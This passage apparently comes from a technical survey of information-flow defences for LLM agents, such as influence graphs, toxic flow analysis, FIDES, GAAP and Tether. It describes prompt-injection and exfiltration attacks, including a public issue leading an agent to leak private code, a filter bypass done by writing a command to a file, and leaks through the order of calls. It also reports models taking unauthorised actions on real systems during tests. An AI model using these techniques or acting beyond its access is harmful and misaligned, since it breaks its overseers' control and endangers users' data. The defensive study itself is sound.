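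The support deployment has a similar problem. Suppose the memory and email belong to customer service, pull requests belong to engineering, and all multipliers are 1. The distance is then 0.5 between departments (D = 0) and 0.125 within one (D = 1). The support agent and the reporting agent meet at the memory. Their potential is 0.5 because the support agent can write pull requests in engineering while the reporting agent reads in customer service. The company sets θ at 0.5, so the graph has an arrow between the two agents.

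If the company removes the pull request tool, the largest distance falls to 0.125, the distance between email and the memory. The arrow disappears, and the reporting agent drops out of the support agent's reachable set. The support agent's notes reach the dashboard as before.

Small connections can also combine into a large one. The potential depends only on how what one agent writes compares with what the next one reads, not on how far an agent carries information between its own reading and writing. For example, the reporting agent might read in customer service and write to management's dashboard. If another agent reads only that dashboard, the potential between the two agents is zero. Information has then crossed departments through two agents, but the graph has no arrow showing it. Parisel sets a separate limit on how far apart one agent's permissions may be, which would catch this case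 only if the limit were below 0.5.

Parisel presents the method as a way to select configurations for review and does not claim that it establishes noninterference. Setting θ to zero would restore an arrow for every meeting. The graph could then support a proof of noninterference if the list of permissions was complete and programs such as the build server counted as agents. The company could use this full graph to determine what is out of reach, and the influence potential to decide which connections to review first.

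The method also checks for agents that can influence their own approver. In the same finance example, the agent seeking the release supplies the evidence that the deciding agent reads. Parisel calls this decision manipulation. The support deployment would have the same weakness if the company replaced the human reviewer with another agent, because the support agent writes both the code and the description that the reviewing agent would read.

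### The lethal trifecta

Some security tools search the graph for dangerous patterns instead of listing everything reachable. The best-known pattern is the *lethal trifecta*, which Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) defines as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, untrusted content can instruct it to send the private data out. The GitHub attack described earlier fits the pattern, because the agent had access to a private repository, read a public issue and could post public comments.

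Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced *toxic flow analysis* to find such combinations before an attacker does. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The first builds a graph of the orders in which an agent might use its tools, and labels each tool with properties such as how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The second finds sequences of tool uses that would violate a security rule and scores each one. The analysis can also use records of what deployed agents did.

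Invariant Labs argues that a proper analysis has to consider every combination of tools, which would be over a million for an agent with 20 tools. Finding the trifecta is much easier. It only requires checking whether the agent has at least one tool with each of the three properties, because adding tools to a combination that already has all three cannot make it safe.

The support agent clearly matches the pattern. Tickets and web pages are untrusted, customer records are private, and the agent can send information out by email or in a search query. Many useful agents will match for equally ordinary reasons, so a match only means that the company needs some control over what information the agent sends out.

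A deployment can also be unsafe without matching the trifecta. The trifecta describes leaks, and an attacker who wants to damage production doesn't need private data. If the company removed the customer records, the deployment would no longer match, but a malicious ticket could still influence a pull request. So the company also needs to search for paths from untrusted sources to consequential actions.

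Checking each agent separately can also miss a trifecta that spans several agents. Suppose only the reporting agent can read customer records, only the support agent can send email, and both can write to a shared memory. Neither agent has direct access to everything the trifecta requires, but data can still get from the records to email through the memory. A graph search that starts from the private data and continues through both agents finds this path.

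The two announcements of toxic flow analysis give no figures for how many dangerous flows it finds or how many false alarms it raises. Thoughtworks described the technique in November 2025 as promising but still in its early stages.

### Chains that appear in no call graph

Programmers often look for routes through software with a *call graph*, which has an arrow from one function to another if the first calls the second. An agent's tools usually look unconnected in such a graph because they do not call each other. Instead, the model chooses each tool while the agent is running, and information passes between tools through a file, a database, a browser session or the model's context.

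Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, give the example of an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol. One tool runs commands but rejects any that contain a forbidden word, and the other writes files. An agent can get past the check by writing a forbidden command to a file and then asking the first tool to run the file. Neither tool's source code contains a call to the other.

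An influence graph has a path from each tool to every other tool, because the agent receives results from every tool and supplies arguments to every tool. With 20 tools, that makes 380 paths. The graph should include them all, but it doesn't show which ones could do harm.

Zha and colleagues built a program, SCAN-MCP, to narrow them down. It first finds the code behind each tool on a server and extracts the relevant parts. A language model then lists where untrusted information could enter each tool and what sensitive operations the tool performs. The model also assesses, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the first could feed information to the second or make its use possible.

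Fixed rules filter the chains of tools in the graph. A chain must begin with a tool that takes untrusted input, end with one that could affect the server or send data over the network, include at least one connection that carries data, and contain no more than four tools. For each chain that passes, a language model writes a test with a specific expected effect, such as the appearance of a particular file. SCAN-MCP counts a chain with such a test as a report, but the report is confirmed only after a person runs the test in an isolated environment and sees the effect.

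The researchers applied SCAN-MCP to 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains of tools. They then tested all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124 (83%). For chains alone, they confirmed 19 of 20.

They also checked whether the confirmed chains depended on the earlier tools. Using only the last tool in each chain, with the same starting conditions and privileges, they could not reproduce the effect in any of the 19 cases. Reviewing each tool by itself would probably have missed these problems. One chain from the wider study could send a private local file to an attacker's website through a widely used browser tool. The tool's developers first considered the report out of scope, but changed how the tool handled file uploads about two weeks later.

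The confirmed chains came from only nine servers. Servers with 50 or more tools account for 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none of those in the sample, so the 83% figure may not hold for large servers. Several reports can describe the same flaw, so the 27,123 reports are not a count of separate vulnerabilities.

The researchers checked the connections that SCAN-MCP kept and found about 98% of them correct. This low rate of false alarms helps whoever has to investigate the reports. But to show that something is out of reach, the company needs to know how many real connections the program missed, and the study has much less evidence on this. Rejections made up 79% of the program's 9,871 recorded decisions about connections, and nobody measured how many of them were mistakes.

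When the researchers removed the filters that require evidence from the code, the number of reports rose from 150 to 519, and only 32% were correct. But the unfiltered version found all 124 of the original confirmed problems plus 44 more. Eight of those 44 were chains, so the filters had discarded eight of the 27 chains that the researchers could confirm. Both versions may have missed other chains, so the true share of missed chains could be higher.

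SCAN-MCP also excludes some connections by design. It leaves out the 10.7% of tools whose code it could not find, and it considers only chains within one server, although an agent may use several. If an agent uses five servers with ten tools each, 2,000 of the 2,450 ordered pairs of tools are on different servers.

A single deployment can easily afford to check those pairs. SCAN-MCP's checks cost about $0.0004 per pair on a server with 22 tools, so checking 2,450 pairs would cost about a dollar. Checking every pair among all 90,200 tools would cost more than $3 million. Working out which files, credentials and network services the servers share is harder, but a company knows this much better for its own systems than researchers do for thousands of public ones.

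### Looking inside tools and across servers

The influence graph treats a tool as a single component, although a tool is a small program. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a program that analyses the inside of a tool. It searches forwards from the arguments the tool receives and backwards from the sensitive operations it can perform, such as running a command. Where the two searches meet, there may be a path from the request to the operation. MCP-BiFlow then discards paths on which an effective check stops the harmful input.

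MCP-BiFlow also checks what a tool returns for outside information, since hostile text can reach the model that way. Even a tool meant only for writing usually returns a status message, so most arrows from an agent to a tool need an arrow back.

The MCP-BiFlow study measures how many known vulnerabilities the program finds, which the SCAN-MCP study did not. Of 32 publicly confirmed vulnerabilities, MCP-BiFlow detected 30, while the best of four existing analysers detected 11. MCP-BiFlow missed the other two because it could not yet track some of the ways code passes data between functions. Public vulnerabilities are probably easier to detect than unknown ones, so 30 out of 32 is likely an optimistic estimate. Because all 32 cases were real vulnerabilities, the test does not measure false alarms.

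Hou and colleagues also analysed 15,452 repositories and found 549 groups of possible problems. After manual review, they confirmed 118 paths in 87 servers, 111 of which allowed an attacker to run code. The other 431 groups are not all false alarms, because the standards for disclosure were strict. The main benefit of this analysis for an influence graph is the detail it adds. If it shows that a tool's input cannot reach its dangerous operation, the company can split the tool into smaller components and remove the false path. This depends on the analysis finding every path, which Hou and colleagues do not claim it does, since unusual code can hide some.

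Neither program follows information from one server to another. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) considers attacks that combine tools from several servers. One tool brings in hostile text, another reads private data and a third sends the data out, which together complete the lethal trifecta. The study found that 1,062 of 12,230 tools (8.7%) could play a part in such an attack. These tools were on 370 of the 1,360 servers examined (27%). The figures count tools that could be used in an attack, not working chains of tools. Which tools come together depends on what each user installs, so a server can be harmless in one deployment and complete a dangerous path in another.

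Information also crosses between servers when there is no attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office and programming tasks on eight servers, including a file system, a database and a browser. They planted fake passwords and keys in the data and checked whether the agents copied them elsewhere. Some tasks required an exact copy of everything, so the researchers analysed those separately. Their main measure covers tasks where the agent could have left the credentials out, such as writing a summary or a script.

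Across five models and 3,615 runs, agents copied credentials unnecessarily in 11.5% to 41.3% of the relevant runs, depending on the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 alone, the rate ranged from zero on some routes to 74.4% on another, and flows that began in the browser were among the worst. By one statistical measure, the type of route explained about twice as much of the variation as the choice of model. This supports starting from the graph, since switching to a better model may leave the same dangerous route in place.

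The detector looked for exact matches with the planted credentials or long pieces of them, so it would have missed any that an agent encoded or paraphrased. Instructions to protect credentials reduced unnecessary copying to as little as 0.3%, but the effect varied between models. An arrow should stay in the graph even when an instruction makes its use rare, because the path still exists and an injected instruction or a change of model could make its use common again.

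### A connection nobody knew about

The connections in the cases so far can be found by examining the tools. A mistake in the surrounding network can add an arrow that is in none of their code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Anthropic had reported in July that neither it nor the partner that built the tests knew about the connection at the time.

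The testers' picture of the system was missing an arrow for an existing connection from the test machines to the internet. That connection put a vast number of outside systems within the models' reach. Reviewing the models' tools more carefully would not have revealed it if the reviewers had assumed the tools could act only inside the simulation.

The statement in the instructions could not block the connection. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a different incident, in which an agent could reach both a database and its backups, and makes the same point that the possible damage depends on what the agent is able to do, which a warning in the prompt does not change. The company can therefore omit the arrow from the support agent to the web if a firewall blocks the connection and the agent cannot change the firewall's settings, but not merely because the prompt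 tells the agent not to contact outside websites.

Anthropic had difficulty finding all the incidents even after it knew what to look for. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. That search did not include another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, where the company found the fourth incident in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public network addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

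The support company can use its own logs in the same way. Any recorded connection without a matching arrow proves that the graph is incomplete. Even if every recorded connection has an arrow, others may be missing, because a route may exist for years before anything uses it. The company can also test for missing arrows directly, for example by trying to reach an outside address from a machine that should be isolated. A failed attempt rules out only the route tested, so the company would have to test other routes too, and repeat the tests after every change to the network.

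A separate incident happened on a connection that the testers knew about. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. An accurate graph would have shown this connection as a place to watch, but the testers would still have needed a way to check each action before it took effect.

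## Taint tracking while the agent runs

The influence graph shows that a customer's ticket can reach production, but on most days no ticket does. To stop harmful runs without stopping all the others, the company has to know which of the possible paths a given run has used. It can learn this through *taint tracking*, in which the software carries the labels described earlier along with the data as the agent works and checks them before each consequential action. If the agent opens no web page during a run, nothing in that run gets a label from the web.

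Ordinary logs also record runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that turn such records into a graph of a single run, and finds that few are reported to have any protection against tampering. In *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), the agent itself reports where each argument of a tool call came from, and further checks compare the call with earlier legitimate runs. The system blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. But a model that follows an injected instruction can also misreport its sources. Taint tracking avoids this problem because ordinary code attaches the labels and the model cannot change them.

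### Lattices of labels

In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a *lattice*. A lattice has an order, written ⊑, where a ⊑ b means data with label a may flow to a place with label b. Any two labels also have a join, a ⊔ b, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

Integrity labels are ordered trusted ⊑ untrusted, and confidentiality labels are ordered public ⊑ secret. Pairing the two gives a product lattice with four labels, from (trusted, public) at the bottom to (untrusted, secret) at the top. The middle labels, (untrusted, public) and (trusted, secret), are not ordered relative to each other, so data with one label may not flow to a place with the other. An agent that has read both a stranger's message and a private file gets the join of these two labels, (untrusted, secret).

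The sets of permitted readers described earlier also form a lattice, in which fewer readers means more restrictive and the join is the intersection. An intersection can leave a recipient in as well as out. In an example from Microsoft, Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco has written to Alex to ask about them. If Priya sent the figures to Alex alone, only Alex may read a reply based on both emails. If Priya also copied Marco in, the result is

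{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

and Alex's agent can send Marco the reply.

### The FIDES loop

Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES that adds labels to the agent loop. It works as follows:

1. Label the inputs. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Each tool result arrives with its own label, or with a separate label for each field.
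2. Join them into the context. The context's label is the join of the labels of all the messages in it.
3. Query the model and give its output the context's label. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context shaped the output, so the software assumes that all of them did.
4. Check the policy before the call. If the requested call violates the policy, the software does not run it. In the experiments, the planner then received a message about the violation and could try something else.
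5. Label the result and everything written. The new label is the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and everything the tool may read. It goes on the result and on every storage location the tool may write to.

The result then enters the context and the loop starts again. Step 5 depends on a list of what each tool may read and write, so an omission from that list hides a flow, just as a missing arrow does in the influence graph.

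Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first, for consequential actions, permits a call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second, for confidentiality, permits a call to send information out only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read that information.

The company could apply the first policy to pull requests, so that any pull request the agent opens after reading a ticket needs approval. Applying it to email would make the agent useless, because every reply follows a ticket and every ticket is untrusted. Under the confidentiality policy alone, the agent can answer customers, but a hostile ticket could still make it promise a refund. Costa and colleagues point out that this policy limits where information can go after an injection succeeds but does not prevent the injection.

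FIDES also hides some tool results from the model in variables, which the section on declassification and endorsement explains.

### A public issue and private code

The GitHub attack described earlier is a good test of the labels. In that attack, an issue in a public repository led an agent to post private code. Microsoft labels content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private.

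| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to handle an issue | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The agent reads the public issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The agent reads the private repository | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to comment on the issue | untrusted, private | the software blocks the call |

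The software lets the agent read the private repository even though the attacker requested this. It blocks only the comment, because the policy forbids posting to a public place from a context that is both untrusted and private. It would block a harmless comment at that point too. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

A sample Microsoft policy for a messaging tool allows any message the agent composes in a trusted context, even if some recipients are not allowed to read the contents, because no injection can have caused the message. This makes sense as a defense against outsiders, but it doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent that has read only trusted private files can post them in the wrong channel and still pass the check.

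The labels are also reliable only if everything in a private repository is trustworthy. If the support agent copies a paragraph from a ticket into a pull request in the company's private repository, another agent that reads the pull request through GitHub will receive the customer's words labeled as trusted.

### Secrets in the order of calls

Taint tracking follows *explicit flows*, in which information travels in content that the agent copies or transforms. *Implicit flows* carry information through the agent's choice of action. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, a property that covers only explicit flows.

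Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two states of the stored data differ only in their secrets. Let g be the effect that one particular sequence of tool calls has on the stored data. Explicit secrecy holds if, for every sequence that a run can follow,

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Noninterference would instead require run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂), where the two runs may make different calls because the secrets differ. Explicit secrecy fixes the calls first and then varies the secrets, so it does not cover anything an observer can learn from which calls the agent makes.

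Suppose the company gives the support agent two tools that take no arguments. One opens a help page and the other opens a status page, both on an outside firm's site. The agent reads in Ana's record whether her account is overdue. If it is, the agent opens the help page first, and otherwise the status page. Neither call sends anything from the record, so a given sequence of calls leaves the same entries in the firm's visitor log whatever the record contains, and explicit secrecy holds. The confidentiality policy has no arguments to check and permits both calls. Yet the firm can tell from the order of the visits whether Ana owes money. With 20 calls, each to one of the two pages, the agent can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences, enough to transmit any six-digit code.

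Costa and colleagues reject full noninterference as too restrictive. It would in effect forbid any call that may write somewhere public after any call that may read a secret, so the support agent could not search the web after opening a customer's record. They use a weaker definition instead, and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. The weaker definition also leaves out timing and the length of network packets, and it assumes a deterministic model.

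The gap is smaller for integrity. The policy on consequential actions checks the label on the tool call as well as the labels on its arguments, so it blocks a forbidden action even if untrusted text influenced only the choice of tool. Untrusted text can still cause the agent not to act. For example, text in a ticket might lead the agent to decide that a real bug needs no pull request, and no policy check would run because the agent would make no call.

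### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Its attacks hide instructions in the data that tools return, for example to make the agent send money to the attacker. Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attack goal in the same setting. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the attack that had worked best against it.

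Without policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections and FIDES carried out 21. A defence that removed unneeded tools at the start let through 20. With policy checks, neither FIDES nor the ordinary agent carried out any. These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks, including ones that changed the text of an answer but not the agent's actions. A support agent can do harm just by giving a customer a false answer.

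The labels were also unusually good because the researchers, unlike a company deploying an agent, knew in advance which fields the attacks would use. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it.

The policy checks cost many tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
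|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. By keeping untrusted text out of the context, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks in three settings. It completed fewer in travel, where most tools could run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o struggled to use the hidden variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 percentage points.

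Both models date from 2024, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes with variables, but they still cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to stop. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the correct tool calls depend on what the agent reads. Most of the support agent's work is like this, since it must read the ticket to learn whether there is a bug to fix.

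### Overtainting

Labels only ever become more restrictive as the context grows. *Overtainting* is the point at which they have spread so widely that they no longer help anyone decide what to check. Suppose the support agent answers several customers in one conversation:

| The agent reads | Who may read the context | Who can get a reply without review |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ticket and record | Ana, staff | Ana |
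| Ben's ticket and record | staff | no customer |
| Cara's ticket and record | staff | no customer |

The agent can answer Ana without review if it hasn't yet opened Ben's ticket. Once it opens Ben's ticket, every later reply needs review, even if it uses nothing from the other customers' records. If the company handles its 200 daily tickets in conversations of ten, 20 replies need no review and 180 do. Starting a new conversation for each ticket reduces the reviews to zero, as long as the agent reads nothing else that came from another customer.

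Starting a new conversation for each ticket doesn't help with integrity. If the first of the 20 calls for each ticket reads the ticket, the other 19 are labeled untrusted, which is 3,800 of the day's 4,000 calls. A pull request that contains code from a hostile ticket gets the same label as one that fixes a spelling mistake the agent noticed.

The problem is older than Denning's lattice. In 1969 Clark Weissman introduced the *high-water mark*, under which any file a user opened took on the highest classification the user had open at the time. Looking up a word while writing a secret report made the dictionary secret, and over time files drifted towards the highest classification. Step 5 of the FIDES loop can restrict stored data in the same way. If the agent updates a shared file of reply templates after reading both Ana's and Ben's records, only staff may read the templates from then on,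 and every later conversation that opens them takes on the same restriction.

Finer labels slow the drift. Researchers have also tried to identify which parts of the context influenced an output, as a later section describes. Another approach is to keep data out of the model's context.

### Tracking data inside a plan

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* with GAAP, a system for personal assistants. The model writes a short program, called a plan, instead of calling tools directly. Plans can contain only tool calls and if-statements. A plan might read a file, look up Alice's email address and send her the file. GAAP runs the plan, so the file's contents and the address pass from one instruction to the next without going through the model.

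In GAAP, each private item has its own label, such as "date of birth" or a file name. An instruction that uses an earlier result inherits that result's labels. Before a tool call, GAAP checks whether the user has agreed to share the items named in the call's labels with the recipient. If no answer is on record, it prompts the user and stores the reply.

Because GAAP has the whole plan, it can also track implicit flows. When an if-statement depends on private data, GAAP adds that data's label to every instruction between the if-statement and the point where the branches meet again. In the earlier example, both visits to the outside firm's pages would carry the label of Ana's account status, and GAAP would ask before making either. A blocked call returns an error with the same labels and the plan continues, so an outsider cannot learn the secret by seeing the plan stop.

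GAAP trusts neither the model nor the user's prompt, so it is relevant to what the agent itself might do as well as to outsiders. However, it protects only confidentiality, so it would not stop a pull request that deletes a security check but leaks nothing private. It also relies on descriptions of what each tool can return. If a service is wrongly described as never returning a password, GAAP will not label its output as containing one.

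Stanley and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of 20 tasks using GPT-5.6-Sol, and no attack leaked data from GAAP. All seven succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five did against an agent with a second model judging its calls. GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent, and overtainting caused none of the failures. It did about as well as the unprotected agent on AgentDojo, and about 10% worse on AgentDyn, whose tasks require more adaptation. In both the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tests, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results measure how writing plans affects performance but not how refusing permissions does.

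The plans raised the cost of running the two benchmarks from $28.25 to $80.78 and the average task time from 28 seconds to 188. GAAP also asked the user 1.5 questions per task, down from 3.8 when it could not reuse earlier answers. At that rate, the support company would get 300 questions a day, which would take two and a half hours to answer at 30 seconds each. The real number could be higher, because a support agent keeps meeting new customers and so can probably reuse fewer answers than a personal assistant that writes to the same few contacts.

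When the model has to see a result before deciding what to do next, GAAP asks permission to show the model that result and puts the result's labels on every call in the next plan. A support agent that must read each ticket closely would often need this, which would make its labels about as coarse as those of FIDES.

### Tracking files and system calls

A coding agent is harder to track, because a single command can start a program that reads hundreds of files and contacts a server, and the text of the command may show none of this. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) tracks what the program does instead. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system to open a file or send data), and holds back all network traffic. If the recorded actions satisfy the policy, Tether makes the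 changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

In the researchers' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and the copy, but the copy gives the report the inventory's label, so Tether blocks the second upload. The inventory never entered the agent's context, so the context stays clean and the agent can still upload public files.

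System calls show which files a program accessed, but not what it did with their contents. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that information passed from the first to the second. The influence graph has the same false-path problem, but here it is limited to what happened in one run.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 17 of those 74, a command such as a search through every file had opened secret files that the task didn't need. On the same runs, the automated check that Anthropic uses in Claude Code blocked 91.6% of the attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave that check Tether's policy in writing, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also fewer attacks (89.2%).

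The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether can fully trace. This excludes runs with database queries or programs that keep running in the background, which Tether can currently block but can't follow data through. The score also excludes attacks that depend on the meaning of permitted content, such as malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need someone or something to inspect the content. The researchers also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so new tasks would probably produce more errors.

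Like GAAP, Tether treats the model as untrusted. The researchers had another model attack Tether, and the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it found, such as a way of giving one file two names that Tether had missed. They also used a computer to prove that Tether's 24 policy rules enforce seven properties, including that secret files never enter the agent's context. The proofs cover the rules but not the tracing, and Tether does not guarantee protection against implicit flows.

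The support company could use the same technique on its build server. If a merged change contained instructions to connect to the payroll database, the attempt would appear in the system calls even if the code had looked harmless to the reviewer. Tether cannot follow data inside a database, so it would have to block all such connections, including legitimate ones that update the database's layout.

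### What Microsoft and GitHub have released

FIDES became available to outside developers on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains how developers mark tools that must not run in an untrusted context and set the highest confidentiality each tool may send out. When a call violates these limits, the framework blocks it or asks a person. The announcement lists overtainting as a known limitation, meaning that once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes it. Microsoft is considering letting labels weaken when the software shortens a long conversation, which would be risky because the shorter version can still contain an attacker's instruction.

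Developers have to label their own data sources, so the default for unlabeled ones matters. According to the May announcement, the framework would treat output from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's current documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, which is safer against injection but no safer for secrets, because an unlabeled customer database still counts as public. The documentation also describes a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, and lists the feature as available only in Python.

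By June 2026 Microsoft and GitHub had also added experimental labels to two products. GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to its repositories, can attach a label to each result if the developer switches the feature on. The labels travel in a general-purpose field of the MCP message that other software can ignore. GitHub's code for the labels, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), defines them but leaves enforcement to a separate service. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, can keep a single label for its whole context and check it before calling certain GitHub tools. The check did not yet cover all GitHub tools, or any tools from other MCP servers.

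GitHub had already announced a blunter control in December 2025, a "Lockdown mode" for its MCP server that restricts content posted by untrusted contributors in public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This keeps some hostile text away from the agent, but an agent that answers strangers' bug reports needs to read what they write.

The support agent's ticket system, web search and customer records would all need labels too. Microsoft has published a gateway that can add them to MCP servers that lack their own. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. A quicker option uses the hints MCP tools can provide, such as whether they only read data or connect to the outside world. The gateway can then treat everything from the outside world as untrusted and everything behind a login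 as private, but these labels are coarser and depend on the hints being accurate. Microsoft planned to propose a common format for labels and policies to the developers of MCP.

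## Declassification and endorsement as controlled exceptions

Because labels only ever become more restrictive, they eventually block things the company wants to happen. Suppose Ana reports that the company's program crashes when she imports a large file. The support agent's memory contains a note from Ben's case with a workaround that would help her. Only Ben and the staff may read that note, so a reply that combines it with Ana's ticket has the readers

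{Ana, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}

and the software won't send it to Ana. Integrity labels cause similar trouble with her bug report. Any pull request that follows from a ticket is untrusted, although fixing the bugs that customers report is part of the agent's job.

The company therefore needs exceptions. *Declassification* deliberately lets confidential information go to more readers, such as when the workaround goes to Ana. *Endorsement* deliberately lets the software treat untrusted information as trusted, such as when it accepts Ana's report as a reason to change code. The labels otherwise control where content can go, even after it is copied or transformed, so content that breaks the ordinary rules has to pass through an exception. This makes each exception a candidate oversight point. A deployment might make 4,000 tool calls a day and have only five exceptions, although each could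 run hundreds of times.

### Four dimensions of a release

Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* sorts release policies by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. The table applies each dimension to the email about the workaround.

| Dimension | A rule for the email | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What | The email may contain one workaround and nothing else from the case notes | A hostile ticket determines which case the workaround comes from |
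| Who | Only a support manager may authorise the release | The manager authorises a message that also contains Ben's address |
| Where | Case notes may reach email only through one release step | The release step passes on whatever the agent gives it |
| When | The release may happen only after engineers have confirmed the workaround | After that, the agent sends the rest of the note too |

The rule about *what* has an exact form. Let workaround(n) be the workaround in note n, and let email(n) be the message that results when the memory contains that note. For any two possible notes m and n, the rule requires

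workaround(m) = workaround(n) implies email(m) = email(n)

Changing Ben's name or address in the note must therefore not change the email. Noninterference would require email(m) = email(n) for every pair of notes, so Ana would not receive the workaround either.

Letting code reach production only through the pull-request reviewer is an example of a *where* rule. *When* rules can refer to an earlier event, as in the table, or to computing effort. For example, some cryptographic systems guarantee only that nobody can work out the whole secret in a feasible amount of computing time.

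A policy that covers one dimension can fail through another. In Sabelfeld and Sands's example, a shop may reveal at most four digits of a card number per purchase, but no rule governs who chooses the digits. An attacker who asks for different digits each time learns all 16 in four purchases without breaking the rule.

An exception can also hide unrelated leaks. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a naive policy that exempts any run containing a declassification from leak checks. An agent would have the same flaw if a manager's approval of one message reset the label of the whole context to public, because the agent could then release everything else in the context too. The software should relabel only the text that it releases.

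The four dimensions also apply to endorsement. A company might trust a file only after checking its digital signature (a *when* rule), or trust only one field of a form (a *what* rule).

### Robust declassification

The shop's mistake was to let the attacker take part in the decision. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced *robust declassification* in 2001 to rule this out. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a short program in which z is secret and y is public:

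```
if x then y := declassify(z)
else skip
```

The declassification is robust only if an attacker can neither set x, which determines whether the program releases anything, nor copy a different secret into z, which would change what it releases.

Let out(s, a) be what the attacker observes when the secrets are s and the attacker's input is a. A simple version of the definition requires, for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and all inputs a₁ and a₂,

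out(s₁, a₁) = out(s₂, a₁) if and only if out(s₁, a₂) = out(s₂, a₂)

If one input does not help the attacker tell two possible secrets apart, no other input does either. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches, so the company can judge its releases of information by what happens when nobody attacks.

Suppose the agent emails order details to anyone who quotes the order number in a ticket. Ben is not allowed to know Ana's address, which might be in Leeds or York. The reply he gets is the same in both cases if he quotes his own order number but differs if he quotes Ana's, so the release is not robust. Ben had no permission to release anything, and restricting who may use the email tool would not have stopped him. The company could fix this by taking the order from the account Ben is logged in to, so that nothing he writes affects whose details he receives.

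The equation is slightly too strict. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden) considers a program that takes two values from the attacker and uses a secret to pick which one to return. An attacker who supplies two different values learns the secret, while one who supplies the same value twice learns nothing. The equation fails only because the second attacker chose useless inputs. The paper's definition disregards such inputs.

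A support agent cannot be fully robust if it releases a workaround only when a customer writes in, because the customer's untrusted message influences the release. Myers and colleagues define a weaker property, *qualified robustness*, under which a system may endorse particular untrusted inputs and then let them influence a release. The safety of the release depends on what the system endorses.

### Transparent endorsement

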